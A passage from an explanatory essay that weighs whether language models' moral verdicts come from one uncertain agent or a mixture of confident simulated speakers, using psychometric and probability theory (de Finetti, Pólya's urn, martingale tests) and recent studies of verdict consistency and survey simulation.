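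A seven-point scale reveals more than a choice between two verdicts. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models place themselves between two options on 78 dilemmas, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm. The average probability of a model's most likely position ranged from about 0.69 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to nearly 1 for Qwen-3.7-Max, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.98. Qwen's most likely position was at one end of the scale on 62% of the dilemmas, while Claude's were spread evenly over all seven positions. So when Claude gives a moderate answer, it gives nearly the same one every time. Speakers sure of opposite views would instead give answers at the two ends of the scale. Claude's consistency is therefore some of the better evidence for a single character with graded opinions. A mixture of speakers could produce the same pattern only if some of them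 firmly held the moderate position.

Models that are less consistent from one answer to the next can still give each verdict at a very steady frequency. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Luna's average stance moved by only 0.001 between rounds of identical prompts. We would expect this steadiness whether the model is many confident speakers or one uncertain agent.

### What rewording changes

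If a model is undecided, a small change in wording should be enough to change its verdict. To test this, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measured the entropy of 14 repeated verdicts on each dilemma and compared one further verdict on the original with a verdict on a reworded version. In all four models, verdicts flipped more often on dilemmas with higher entropy, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49 in the results section (0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract). The fitted chance of a flip rose from 15–25% at a normalized entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4.

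Much of this relationship would appear even if rewording had no effect, because verdicts that vary anyway will often differ between any two runs. If the model gives only two verdicts on a dilemma, an entropy of 0.4 implies that two runs on the *same* text disagree about 45% of the time, which is in the middle of the 35–55% range. At an entropy of 0.05, they would disagree about 3% of the time, far below the 15–25% range. So rewording had its clearest effect on dilemmas where the model had seemed sure, which doubt doesn't explain. A speaker mixture also predicts the correlation, and it can explain these flips if the new wording makes a different speaker likely.

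How often verdicts change depends heavily on the type of rewording. Adding, removing or changing a minor detail flipped 7.5% of verdicts, no more than the models' own inconsistency. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon, flipped 24.3%. Moving identical instructions from the user's message to the system prompt (the text in which a developer tells the model how to behave) flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, although the model had been self-consistent on 96.1% of dilemmas. The 39% isn't strictly comparable with the 96.1%, because it comes from 100 texts chosen to include equal numbers of four verdict types, two of them unusually unstable. Even so, the gap is hard to explain if the model is one agent with the same doubts in every conversation. The speaker mixture explains it more easily, since forum language and prompt layout are the kinds of clue that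 would change who seems to be answering.

Verdicts were more stable in smaller tests. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared verdicts on ten pairs of paraphrases and found that five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept the same verdict on nine or ten pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Wang and Koch reworded 16 dilemmas twice and found the same favourite position across all three wordings in only 50–75% of cases, depending on the model. However, when the dilemmas were ranked by how strongly the model favoured a given option, the order hardly changed. That pattern fits a single agent whose graded opinion shifts a little with the wording better than it fits one confident speaker giving way to another who disagrees.

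*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) separates the effect of wording from chance. It uses five paraphrases at each of five escalation levels, with 100 trials for every combination. To calculate the stability score, it takes the variance between the paraphrases' verdict frequencies and subtracts the variance expected from random sampling, p(1 − p)/100. A score of 1 means that no variation remains. A model that splits 59–41 under every paraphrase would score 1, whether the split comes from one agent's steady doubt or from a fixed mix of confident speakers.

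A model's style of moral reasoning may be steadier than its verdicts. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded models' explanations by stage of moral development and found that each model's profile was nearly identical across six dilemmas and three types of prompt. People vary much more. Authors drawn at random from the training text would presumably vary too, so the result favours the view that a model has one character, at least in how it explains itself. However, some of the models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices, so a model's verdicts could have a different source from its consistent style of explanation.

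### When a model may decline to choose

Confident speakers have little reason to pass a decision to someone else. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six models could escalate dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a collection of choices about whom a self-driving car should spare, and they escalated 68–100% of them. This seems to fit the view that a model is one uncertain agent. But for most models, extra information meant to help with the decision made little difference to the rate, so they may have learned to escalate anything that resembles an ethical dilemma, however confident they are about the answer.

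Models also sometimes decline to judge when the prompt doesn't ask for a verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, 21% of replies gave no verdict when the prompt contained only the dilemma, compared with 0.2% when it asked for an explanation followed by a verdict. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It cites work in which models failed to show the indecision that people express about hard moral choices. In its own experiments, models that lacked enough information to rank options made assumptions instead of abstaining, such as completing a partial list in alphabetical order. Offering an explicit "uncertain" option stopped this in only some settings, so the lack of such an option explains only part of the apparent certainty.

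## The case that both describe the same behaviour

Much of the evidence for many confident speakers also fits one uncertain agent, and vice versa. On a third view, this overlap is expected, because a language model gives a probability to every possible conversation and the two accounts are two ways of writing out the same probabilities. Neither would be more correct, just as 3 × 4 is no more correct than 2 × 6 as a way of writing 12. The mathematics behind this view, which comes from psychology, game theory and statistics, supports it fully if the speakers can hold any combination of opinions, but much less once someone specifies how many speakers there are or what each of them thinks.

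### Two readings of one probability

Item response theory, a statistical framework for designing tests, assumes that each test-taker has a latent trait, a hidden quantity such as ability that affects their answers. For each level of the trait, it gives the probability of a correct answer. *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models* (Holland, 1990) distinguishes two readings of that probability. On the "stochastic subject" reading, each person's answer is partly random, while on the random sampling reading, the randomness comes from who happens to take the test.

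Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary man, John, who is well below average in intelligence and has a 0.70 probability of answering "2 + 2" correctly. On the first reading, 0.70 is John's own chance of answering correctly, while on the second, 70% of people at John's level are certain to get the answer right and the rest are certain to get it wrong. If we replace "correct" with "permissible" and 0.70 with 0.59, the first reading becomes the single uncertain agent and the second becomes the mixture of speakers.

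Psychologists need an assumption to get from one reading to the other: that the probabilities that hold across people also hold within each person. They call this local homogeneity. *Local Homogeneity in Latent Trait Models* (Ellis and van den Wollenberg, 1993) showed that it doesn't follow from the rest of the theory, and Borsboom and colleagues add that nobody can test it. A test would mean asking the same person the same question many times and wiping their memory after each attempt.

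A language model's memory doesn't need to be wiped between tests, because every run starts fresh. But while we know that John is the same person when he retakes the test, we know only that the network is the same when a model answers in a new run. According to the speaker mixture, the network supplies the speakers, and it may supply a different one in each run. To question one speaker twice from the same state, an experimenter would need a fork test, which copies a conversation partway through and continues each copy separately.

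### Complete plans and step-by-step choices

A poker player can use chance in two ways. She can pick at random, before the game, a complete plan for every situation that might come up, and then follow it. Or she can start without a plan and choose at random at each decision. In 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved that the two methods are equivalent for any player with perfect recall, meaning one who remembers her own earlier moves and what she knew when she made them. For every way of randomising over plans, there is a way of randomising at each decision that gives every outcome the same probability, and vice versa.

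A fully confident speaker is a complete plan for answering moral questions. A mixture of such speakers therefore randomises once, to select a plan, while a single uncertain agent randomises at each question. The model has perfect recall as long as the whole conversation stays in its context.

An agent that decides afresh on each of two dilemmas, saying "permissible" with probability 0.59 each time, behaves exactly like a weighted mixture of four fully confident speakers. One speaker says "permissible" to both and has weight 0.59² = 0.348. Two say "permissible" to one dilemma and "impermissible" to the other, each approving a different action, and each has weight 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242. The last says "impermissible" to both and has weight 0.41² = 0.168. No record of verdicts, however long, could distinguish this mixture from the uncertain agent.

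The conversion also works in the other direction. As in the distributional version of the speaker mixture, an agent that starts without a speaker can match A and B from the running example. Its probability of saying "permissible" starts at 0.59, then rises to 0.92 after a "permissible" verdict or falls to 0.12 after an "impermissible" one.

Perfect recall matters for this second conversion. If the software deleted the first verdict before asking about the second dilemma, a speaker chosen and stored beforehand could still give a matching verdict. But an agent choosing step by step would have no record of its first verdict, so its two verdicts would be unrelated.

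With three dilemmas, there are eight possible speakers. The table shows which weights reproduce an agent that decides afresh and which reproduce speakers A and B.

| Fully confident speaker | Weight that matches the agent that decides afresh | Weight that matches speakers A and B |
|---|---|---|
| "Permissible" to all three | 0.205 | 0.514 |
| "Permissible" to two (three such speakers) | 0.143 each | 0.028 each |
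| "Permissible" to one (three such speakers) | 0.099 each | 0.019 each |
| "Impermissible" to all three | 0.069 | 0.343 |

Both columns describe mixtures of confident speakers. They differ in how much weight goes to speakers whose three verdicts agree.

Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved a general version of this result for common causes. If fever and headaches tend to occur together, doctors look for a disease that explains both, and once they account for the disease, the two symptoms should be unrelated. The paper shows that any set of two-valued variables with a joint probability distribution has a hidden common cause in this sense. In the proof, the hidden cause has one value for each possible pattern of results, and each value determines every result. For ten yes-or-no moral questions, it would have 1,024 values, one for each fully confident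 speaker.

Verdicts from a single run always have a joint distribution, because the model produces them together. Some mixture of confident speakers therefore fits any model's verdicts, and no experiment is needed to show this. Suppes and Zanotti wrote that the artificial character of their own construction "severely limits its scientific interest". A hidden cause with a separate value for every pattern only relabels the patterns, whereas a disease is a useful explanation because one cause accounts for many symptoms.

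A mixture becomes testable if its speakers are few or if their views have to be coherent. Latent class analysis, a method for counting hidden groups, depends on the speakers being few. For coherence, we can use a model that Louis Guttman developed in psychology in the 1940s. According to Sijtsma and Junker's *Item Response Theory* (2006), he assumed that respondents answer with complete certainty and that anyone who can answer a hard question can answer every easier one. If we rank moral dilemmas from the easiest to excuse to the hardest, a speaker who fits this model and excuses one action must also excuse all the milder ones. This allows four of the eight possible patterns of verdicts for three dilemmas, and 11 of the 1,024 for ten. An agent that excuses each action independently with probability 0.59 would produce one of the other patterns in 48% of runs with only three dilemmas. Sijtsma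 and Junker note that real answers are usually messier than Guttman's model predicts, which shows that data can count against it.

Even an unlimited crowd of speakers with fixed views can fail to reproduce a model's verdicts if an experimenter asks about pairs of dilemmas in separate runs. Suppes and Zanotti also worked out when three two-valued variables, each with an even split, can have a joint distribution. One requirement is that the three correlations between pairs add up to at least −1. This is because a speaker with fixed verdicts on three yes-or-no questions must give the same verdict on at least two of them, so the rates of agreement for the three pairs must add up to at least 100%. Suppose a model gives balanced-looking answers, usually approving of one action and condemning the other when a user asks about two. If the verdicts on each pair agreed in only 20% of runs, the total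 would be 60%, and no set of speakers with fixed views and fixed weights could produce it.

A defender of the mixture account could reply that different pairs of questions make different speakers likely to answer. The author-mixture formula allows this, since its weights depend on the context. But if the weights can change freely with every prompt, the account is again compatible with any pattern of verdicts.

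### De Finetti's theorem

So far, each speaker has had a separate opinion on each question. The case is simpler when someone asks the same question repeatedly within one conversation. A series of verdicts is exchangeable if its joint probability doesn't depend on the order of the verdicts. For instance, "yes, yes, no" must be as likely as "no, yes, yes".

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that any endless exchangeable series is a mixture. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, apply the theorem to models that predict sequences. For two verdicts, it means that a particular series of n answers, k of them "yes", has probability

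P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dπ(θ)

where θ is a hidden probability of answering "yes", and π is the distribution from which chance draws θ once, at the start. After that, every answer is an independent draw with probability θ.

Both accounts fit this formula, with different shapes for π. For an agent that decides afresh each time, π puts all its weight on 0.59. For speakers A and B, π puts a weight of 0.6 on 0.95 and a weight of 0.4 on 0.05. Long conversations would distinguish the two accounts. Under the first, about 59% of the answers in every conversation would be "yes", while under the second the share would be about 95% in some conversations and about 5% in the others. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) likewise note in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that one can identify the distribution of θ from whole series but not from single predictions.

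Ye and Namkoong also point out that the hidden θ in de Finetti's theorem is a function of the infinite series itself. With two possible verdicts, θ is the long-run share of "yes" answers. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the series looks as though something existed before the first answer, not that anything did.

The theorem can fail for a finite series of answers, and every real conversation is finite. Suppose an assistant that is asked the same question twice always says yes once and no once. If the two orders each have probability 1/2, the pair of answers is exchangeable. But a speaker with a fixed probability θ of saying yes gives one answer of each kind with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which is at most 1/2, so no mixture of such speakers can match the assistant. *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* includes the more general result that a hidden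 variable that has to affect two answers in the same way can exist only if their correlation is not negative. Suppes and Zanotti likewise note in a paper on quantum physics, *A New Proof of the Impossibility of Hidden Variables*, that exchangeability is equivalent to this kind of symmetry only for infinite series.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman set an upper limit on the error in 1980. If the first k verdicts belong to an exchangeable series of n, some mixture of fixed probabilities gives every possible event involving those k verdicts a probability within 4k/n of the true one. For the first three verdicts of a thousand, the error is at most 0.012. For two verdicts out of two, the limit is 4, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The limit depends on how long the series could have continued without becoming sensitive to order, which we can't learn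 from a short conversation.

### Pólya's urn

The mathematician George Pólya studied an urn that shows how an agent with no fixed opinion could imitate one. The urn contains some "yes" balls and some "no" balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same kind. If the starting weights are a for "yes" and b for "no" (they don't have to be whole numbers), then after n draws, k of them "yes", the next draw is "yes" with probability

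(a + k) / (a + b + n)

An agent might begin undecided and become more inclined to repeat each verdict it gives. If "yes" and "no" each start with a weight of 1, and each verdict adds 1 to its own weight, the first verdict is "yes" with probability 1/2 and the second then matches it with probability 2/3, so the probability of two "yes" verdicts is 1/3. A speaker might instead have a fixed but unknown probability θ of saying "yes", with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of two "yes" verdicts is then the average of θ² over that range, which is also 1/3.

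The match holds for series of any length and for any starting weights. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) explains that averaging over a hidden bias drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) produces Pólya's rule. It also says that researchers have used the rule in controlled studies of prompting.

Small starting weights make the first verdict much more influential. If both weights are 0.1, the second verdict repeats the first with probability 1.1/1.2, or about 0.92. In the equivalent description, where each speaker has a hidden bias, about three-quarters of the speakers would each give one answer at least 95% of the time. The agent's verdicts would look like those of mostly confident speakers, even though it was evenly divided when the conversation began.

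An urn can also come very close to the running example. With starting weights of about 0.144 and 0.100, it gives "yes" first with probability 0.59 and repeats a "yes" with probability 0.92, just as speakers A and B together would. The accounts differ slightly over three verdicts, which are all "yes" with probability 0.518 for the urn and 0.514 for the two speakers. That difference would take about 70,000 runs to reach two standard errors. Even then, it would rule out only exactly two speakers with those probabilities. A larger crowd whose biases follow the right beta distribution would still match the urn perfectly.

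Language models tend to reinforce what they have already written. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) examined models stuck repeating the same passage and found that the probability of the repeated text rose with each cycle. In one setting the probability was high from the beginning, while in another it started low and grew, although the text the models produced was the same. These were word-for-word loops, so they may be a poor guide to moral verdicts, but they show that models can produce identical text with different probabilities.

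Statisticians and psychologists disagree about how to interpret such equivalences. Ye and Namkoong follow de Finetti in preferring to avoid a "fictitious latent parameter" that nobody observes. They equate uncertainty about the hidden quantity with uncertainty about future answers. Borsboom and colleagues argue that latent variables are hard to justify unless they stand for something real. They also point out that indefinitely many theories fit any set of data, so a theory isn't the same thing as the pattern it explains, even if it fits well.

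The third view about language models agrees with de Finetti, and it seems right as long as verdicts are the only evidence. But an urn and a previously chosen speaker already differ before the first answer, and someone who can copy a conversation or look inside the network has evidence beyond the verdicts.

### What order can show

If each speaker has a fixed weight and a fixed probability of giving each answer to each question, the order of the questions cannot matter. The probability of a set of answers is then a weighted average of products, which is the same in any order. A reliable order effect therefore rules out this kind of mixture, however many speakers it has.

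Psychologists usually assume local independence, which means that once we know a respondent's hidden trait, their other answers don't help predict the next one. Sijtsma and Junker give reasons why this can fail for people. Someone who works through 30 arithmetic problems may improve along the way, and a personality questionnaire may lead people to think about themselves. A simulated speaker could also reconsider after writing a verdict. This would be a form of carry-over, the effect of earlier answers in a conversation on later ones.

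Finding no order effect proves even less, because an agent that decides afresh each time, a crowd of confident speakers and a Pólya urn all produce exchangeable verdicts when someone repeats one question. An experimenter who found no order effect could conclude that some hidden parameter θ would describe the series well, but not that a speaker had this θ from the beginning.

The urn passes only because the chance of each verdict is proportional to its weight. If the chance depended on the square of the weight instead, with starting weights of 1 and 1, the series "yes, yes, no" would have probability 1/2 × 4/5 × 1/10 = 0.04, while "yes, no, yes" would have probability 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.05. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* describes a similar rule in a model of online recommendations, where this stronger reinforcement eventually confines a user's clicks to one item. An agent that followed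 such a rule would also end up sounding certain, but the probability of its early verdicts would depend on their order.

Testing for exchangeability makes sense only for answers whose order shouldn't matter. Separate runs of the same prompt meet this condition, but the parameter θ in de Finetti's theorem is then just the frequency of a given verdict, so shuffling the runs can't show whether the answers come from many confident speakers or one uncertain agent.

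Different dilemmas are not exchangeable, even for a respondent whose views never change. Suppose a model independently says "permissible" 59% of the time about the broken promise and 90% of the time about a white lie that spares someone's feelings. The probability of "permissible" for the promise and "impermissible" for the lie is 0.59 × 0.10 = 0.059. If we swap the verdicts, the probability is 0.41 × 0.90 = 0.369. This difference arises because most people find a white lie easier to excuse, and it is not evidence about the number of speakers. Item response theory handles this by giving each question its own curve relating the latent trait to the answer. The dilemmas in the running example are exchangeable only because A has the same probability on all three, and so does B.

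The experimenter can address this by asking about the promise first in half of the runs and about the lie first in the other half, and recording which verdict answers which question. Each half yields four frequencies, one for each combination of verdicts. If the speakers are fixed, the two sets of frequencies should agree apart from sampling error.

Perfect agreement would be surprising in any current model. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that a language model's output depends on the positions of tokens, which violates exchangeability. A small order effect might therefore reflect how the network tracks position and have little to do with anyone's moral views, so what matters is the size of the effect.

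### Martingale tests

Researchers have measured departures from exchangeability using a weaker condition, the martingale property. It requires that, given the answers so far, the probability of "yes" is the same for the next answer as for the answer five or fifty places later, averaged over whatever the model might write in between. Every exchangeable series meets this condition, so a series that fails it cannot be exchangeable, but a series that meets it may still not be exchangeable.

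Falck and colleagues use a drug trial to explain why this matters. Half of the 100 patients have finished the trial, and a company asks a language model to fill in the results for the other 50. The model learns nothing about the drug by making up results. If its average forecast still changes as it writes them, it has produced what Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucinations".

Falck and colleagues used three kinds of simple artificial data: coin tosses with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 probability of heads, numbers from a bell curve, and short statements about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They checked whether the average stayed constant as the model continued the data, and whether an answer predicted the next answer better than it predicted a later one. In the coin experiments,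 they compared the results with the range expected from a predictor that starts with every possible bias equally likely, which is a Pólya urn with starting weights of 1 and 1.

After 50 observed tosses, most models stayed within the expected range when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more frequent with continuations of 100 tosses. In the bell-curve experiment that Falck and colleagues highlight, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed in the experiment with patients. Falck and colleagues concluded that the models were not learning from examples in a Bayesian way, and they suggested that instruction tuning might explain why the 170-billion-parameter GPT-3 model did better on coins than its successors.

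These results come from an earlier generation of models, and long continuations are a severe test. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step, it will lose track at some point in 63% of 100-step continuations. Still, the results are evidence against a perfectly fixed hidden bias, even in a task where the prompt strongly implies that there is one.

In a later paper, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measured the size of these failures. They accept that changing the order of examples changes a model's predictions, which rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but they found that the model's log loss was only slightly higher than an ideal Bayesian predictor's. After 256 coin results, the excess was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B. To avoid infinite penalties, they mixed each prediction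 with a 50–50 guess given 1% weight. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to a simple running frequency, particularly when there were few examples.

An error of 0.02 bits would be too small to hide the difference between the pair of speakers, A and B, and an agent that decides afresh. With the two speakers, knowing the first verdict reduces the entropy of the second from 0.98 bits to 0.45, while with the agent the entropy stays the same. However, Chlon and colleagues supplied the examples themselves and obtained their error figures after 256 of them, while a conversation about morality might contain five verdicts, all written by the model.

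A different version of the test applies to reasoning. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's belief before it reasons predicts the direction in which reasoning changes that belief. A Bayesian reasoner's initial belief shouldn't predict this. If a model that starts 59% in favour of "permissible" usually becomes more confident in that verdict after thinking, it is reinforcing its starting point without new evidence. Neither a fixed mixture of speakers nor an agent that reasons well would produce this pattern, so both accounts need to explain it.

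Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to repeated moral verdicts in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one run. They used 50 questions from three collections covering general knowledge, science and common sense. Because there were only a few possible answers, they could read the exact probabilities from the network instead of estimating them from samples.

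In Kim and colleagues' main illustration, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This early drift violates the martingale property, and therefore exchangeability, so a fixed mixture of fixed speakers could not produce it. The later stability is compatible with such a mixture but, as they acknowledge, a stable average isn't enough to establish even the martingale property.

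Asking for a series also changed what the model answered. On the common-sense questions, Llama's top answer after a long series was correct 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers asked only once. The prompt could be part of the reason, because it included a sample series of mixed letters to show the format, though Kim and colleagues report that the models used the sample only for the layout. Whatever the cause, a split within one long run may be quite different from the verdict frequency across separate runs, so researchers can't simply substitute one for the other.

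Kim and colleagues interpret the settling as a sign that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't access at first. Pólya's urn offers another explanation. Its proportions also settle at a definite value, but that value depends on the early draws and didn't exist beforehand. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's past answers give it information about its own uncertainty, so those answers could shape the belief that emerges.

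Their remedy for the drift would cause problems in a study of confident speakers. They collected up to five answers from separate calls to the model and pasted them into the prompt, which made later answers more stable and, with five, brought accuracy on the common-sense questions back to 78%. Suppose someone did this with a moral question on which runs split 59–41 because different speakers answered in different runs. About 92% of the pasted lists of five would contain both verdicts, whereas speaker A alone would produce a mixed list only 23% of the time. The model would then continue from answers that appear to come from one wavering respondent, even if every answer came from a confident speaker.

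## Whether verdicts on related dilemmas go together

An experimenter can learn more than the frequency of each verdict by asking about several related dilemmas in the same run. Suppose a model judges a broken promise to a dying friend and then a lie that protects a friend's reputation. If confident speakers who excuse one usually excuse the other, the two verdicts will agree more often than expected by chance from their separate frequencies. The verdicts of an agent that decides each case afresh will agree only at the chance rate.

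The data form a table with one row per run and one column per dilemma, and the unit of analysis is the row. A hundred runs of three dilemmas each produce 300 verdicts but only 100 independent observations, because anything particular to a run can affect all three of its verdicts.

### The covariance that a speaker mixture implies

Let X₁ be 1 if the verdict on the promise is "permissible" and 0 if it isn't, and let X₂ do the same for the lie. Speaker z says "permissible" with probability q₁(z) on the promise and q₂(z) on the lie. The averages of these probabilities over all speakers are m₁ and m₂. Under local independence, speaker z says "permissible" to both with probability q₁(z)q₂(z), so across all runs

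P(both "permissible") = Σ w(z) q₁(z) q₂(z)

If the verdicts were unrelated, this probability would be m₁m₂. The covariance is the difference between the two:

Cov(X₁, X₂) = Σ w(z) q₁(z) q₂(z) − m₁m₂ = Σ w(z) [q₁(z) − m₁] [q₂(z) − m₂]

A speaker adds to the covariance by being more permissive than average on both dilemmas, or less permissive on both. With two speakers, the covariance is the product of their two weights and the gaps between them on the promise and on the lie. For A and B in the running example, that is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.1944. Both verdicts are then "permissible" in 0.59² + 0.1944 = 0.543 of runs, compared with 0.348 for the agent that decides afresh. Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single verdict, 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.2419, gives a correlation of about 0.80 for the mixture and 0 for the agent.

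Detecting a difference this large would take few runs. When the true correlation is zero, the standard error of an estimate from n runs is about 1/√n, so a correlation of 0.80 in 25 runs would be four standard errors from zero.

The table shows the five sets of respondents that each had an entropy of 0.98 bits, assuming each respondent has the same probability on both dilemmas.

| Who answers | Both verdicts "permissible" | Correlation |
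|---|---|---|
| One uncertain agent that decides afresh | 0.348 | 0 |
| Two hesitant speakers | 0.360 | 0.05 |
| Two confident speakers and a waverer | 0.489 | 0.58 |
| Two confident speakers (running example) | 0.543 | 0.80 |
| Two speakers with no doubt at all | 0.590 | 1 |

The correlation here is the share of the variance in verdicts that comes from differences between speakers, and the rest comes from each speaker's wavering.

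Johnson and colleagues use the same subtraction. They collect two responses to each input, train a model to predict the pairs, and subtract the product of the two separate probabilities from the probability the model gives to the pair. They prove that if the model is calibrated on pairs, the result equals the covariance of the true probabilities across all the inputs that the model can't distinguish. For a repeated answer, this is the answer's probability multiplied by how much that probability rises once the model is given that answer as the first response. In the running example, 0.59 × (0.9195 − 0.59) is again 0.1944. The proof depends on calibration, however, and an assistant's usual training doesn't ensure that its second verdict is calibrated to anyone's.

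### What a correlation can rule out

If nothing else differed between runs, a clearly positive correlation rules out an agent that decides afresh. It doesn't rule out an agent that settles, which would produce the same correlation of 0.80 as A and B. The correlation could also be positive because the first verdict influenced the second.

A correlation near zero rules out confident speakers who last for the whole run and whose views on the two dilemmas go together. But the model might still switch speakers at every question. Each verdict would then come from a fresh draw between A and B, and both verdicts would be "permissible" in only 0.348 of runs, even though every speaker was confident. Speakers might also last for the whole run but hold unrelated views about promises and lies. So the experimenter needs to say in advance which dilemmas a single moral outlook would connect.

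A correlation of 0.40 would be harder to interpret, because it could come from speakers who persist across questions but waver more than A and B do, or from A and B themselves if the model has an even chance of drawing a new speaker before each question. A third dilemma would help to distinguish these explanations. The correlation between the first and third verdicts would still be 0.40 if the same speaker persisted and each speaker's views were equally strong on all three dilemmas, but it would fall to 0.20 if the model could redraw the speaker before each question.

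### Why separate runs cannot be pooled

Many surveys contain verdicts on related dilemmas, but usually from separate runs. Suppose a researcher has 100 verdicts on the promise and 100 on the lie, each from its own run, and pairs them up. The two verdicts in each pair come from speakers that the model drew independently, so both are "permissible" with probability 0.59², or 0.348, even if every speaker is confident. Pairing them differently doesn't help, because no verdict on the lie came from the same run as a verdict on the promise.

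In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) built an artificial sample as a baseline for a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. They drew each answer independently from the real frequencies for that question. On scales where 1 is a perfect match, the sample scored 0.997 for reproducing the frequencies but only 0.011 for reproducing the correlations between questions.

Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, found a similar loss when language models did the answering. They trained two versions of each of two models on real survey responses. One version answered each question separately, and the other could see its earlier answers. They compared the results with human data using Cronbach's α, which measures how strongly answers to related questions vary together. (For three verdicts by A and B it would be 0.92, and for an agent that decides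 afresh it would be 0.) On a European values survey, in countries left out of training, the Qwen model's α differed from the human α by 0.49 on average when it answered separately and by 0.09 when it answered in sequence. Yet the separate answers matched the human frequencies on single questions more closely. Both versions received the respondent's background, so that information alone wasn't enough to restore the missing correlations. These models had learned from human answers, so the experiment doesn't show which speakers an ordinary assistant contains.

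Pooling runs from different models can also create a correlation that no single model has. Suppose one model returns "permissible" with probability 0.95 on every dilemma and another does so with probability 0.05, with each verdict generated independently. If a table mixes their runs 60–40, the verdicts on any two dilemmas will have a correlation of 0.80, because the two models now correspond to speakers A and B. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, a 2026 analysis of 50 models, uses the model as its unit of analysis, so its correlations describe how models differ from one another. Varying system prompts, temperatures or assigned personas between runs can create correlations in the same way.

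### Fifty-seven questions in one session

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test that used the run as the unit of analysis. The test used a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Each of its 57 items describes a person, such as someone who finds it important to look after those close to them, and asks respondents to rate how similar they are to that person from 1 to 6. Three items measure each of 19 values. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. People who care a lot about independence, for instance, tend to care less about conformity.

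Rozen and colleagues gave six models all 57 items in a single prompt. They did this 300 times for each of five kinds of prompt, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The plain prompt contained only the instructions and the items. The other four also asked the model to answer as a person with a particular value, a set of demographic details, a short invented biography, or a name.

For each kind of prompt, they calculated the correlations between the 19 values across runs and drew a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. They then rotated and shifted this map to fit a map based on data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps. A sum of 0 would mean the maps were identical.

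| Model | Plain prompt, temperature 0 | Assigned value, temperature 0 | Plain prompt, temperature 0.7 | Assigned value, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | no result | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

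With the plain prompt, the answers either hardly varied between runs or were incoherent, with different scores for items about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that we can't treat the models as individuals with coherent value priorities. The plain prompt matters most here because it is the only one that leaves the model to supply any speakers itself. The result is evidence against the view that these models contain a mixture of speakers whose values resemble people's and vary as people's do.

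A large distance from the human pattern of correlations doesn't show that the models decide each question independently. If every run gives power the same score, which is almost guaranteed at temperature 0, there is no variation to correlate. A single character with firm values would also vary very little between runs. And because the distance measures resemblance to the human pattern, a model whose answers were strongly correlated in some other pattern would score badly too.

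The assigned values produced a much more human pattern because, as Rozen and colleagues found, a model told to answer as someone with a certain value gave that value the highest score, its neighbours on the circle high scores, and the values on the far side the lowest. So the models can fill in the rest of a profile from one value, as the author-mixture formula would predict. But the experimenters chose that value. If someone told a model to answer as speaker A in 60% of runs and as B in the other 40%, the verdicts would be correlated even if the model never produced A or B unprompted.

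In a follow-up, *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) prompted seven models with each of ten values, then combined the answers into simulated populations using explicit weights. With equal weights, the average similarity to the human pattern was 79 out of 100. It rose to 83 when they weighted each value by how many people have it as their dominant value and used the unprompted model to represent the 53% who have no dominant value. These results are strong evidence of how well models follow a prompt, but the researchers assembled the mixture themselves.

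### Asking together or separately

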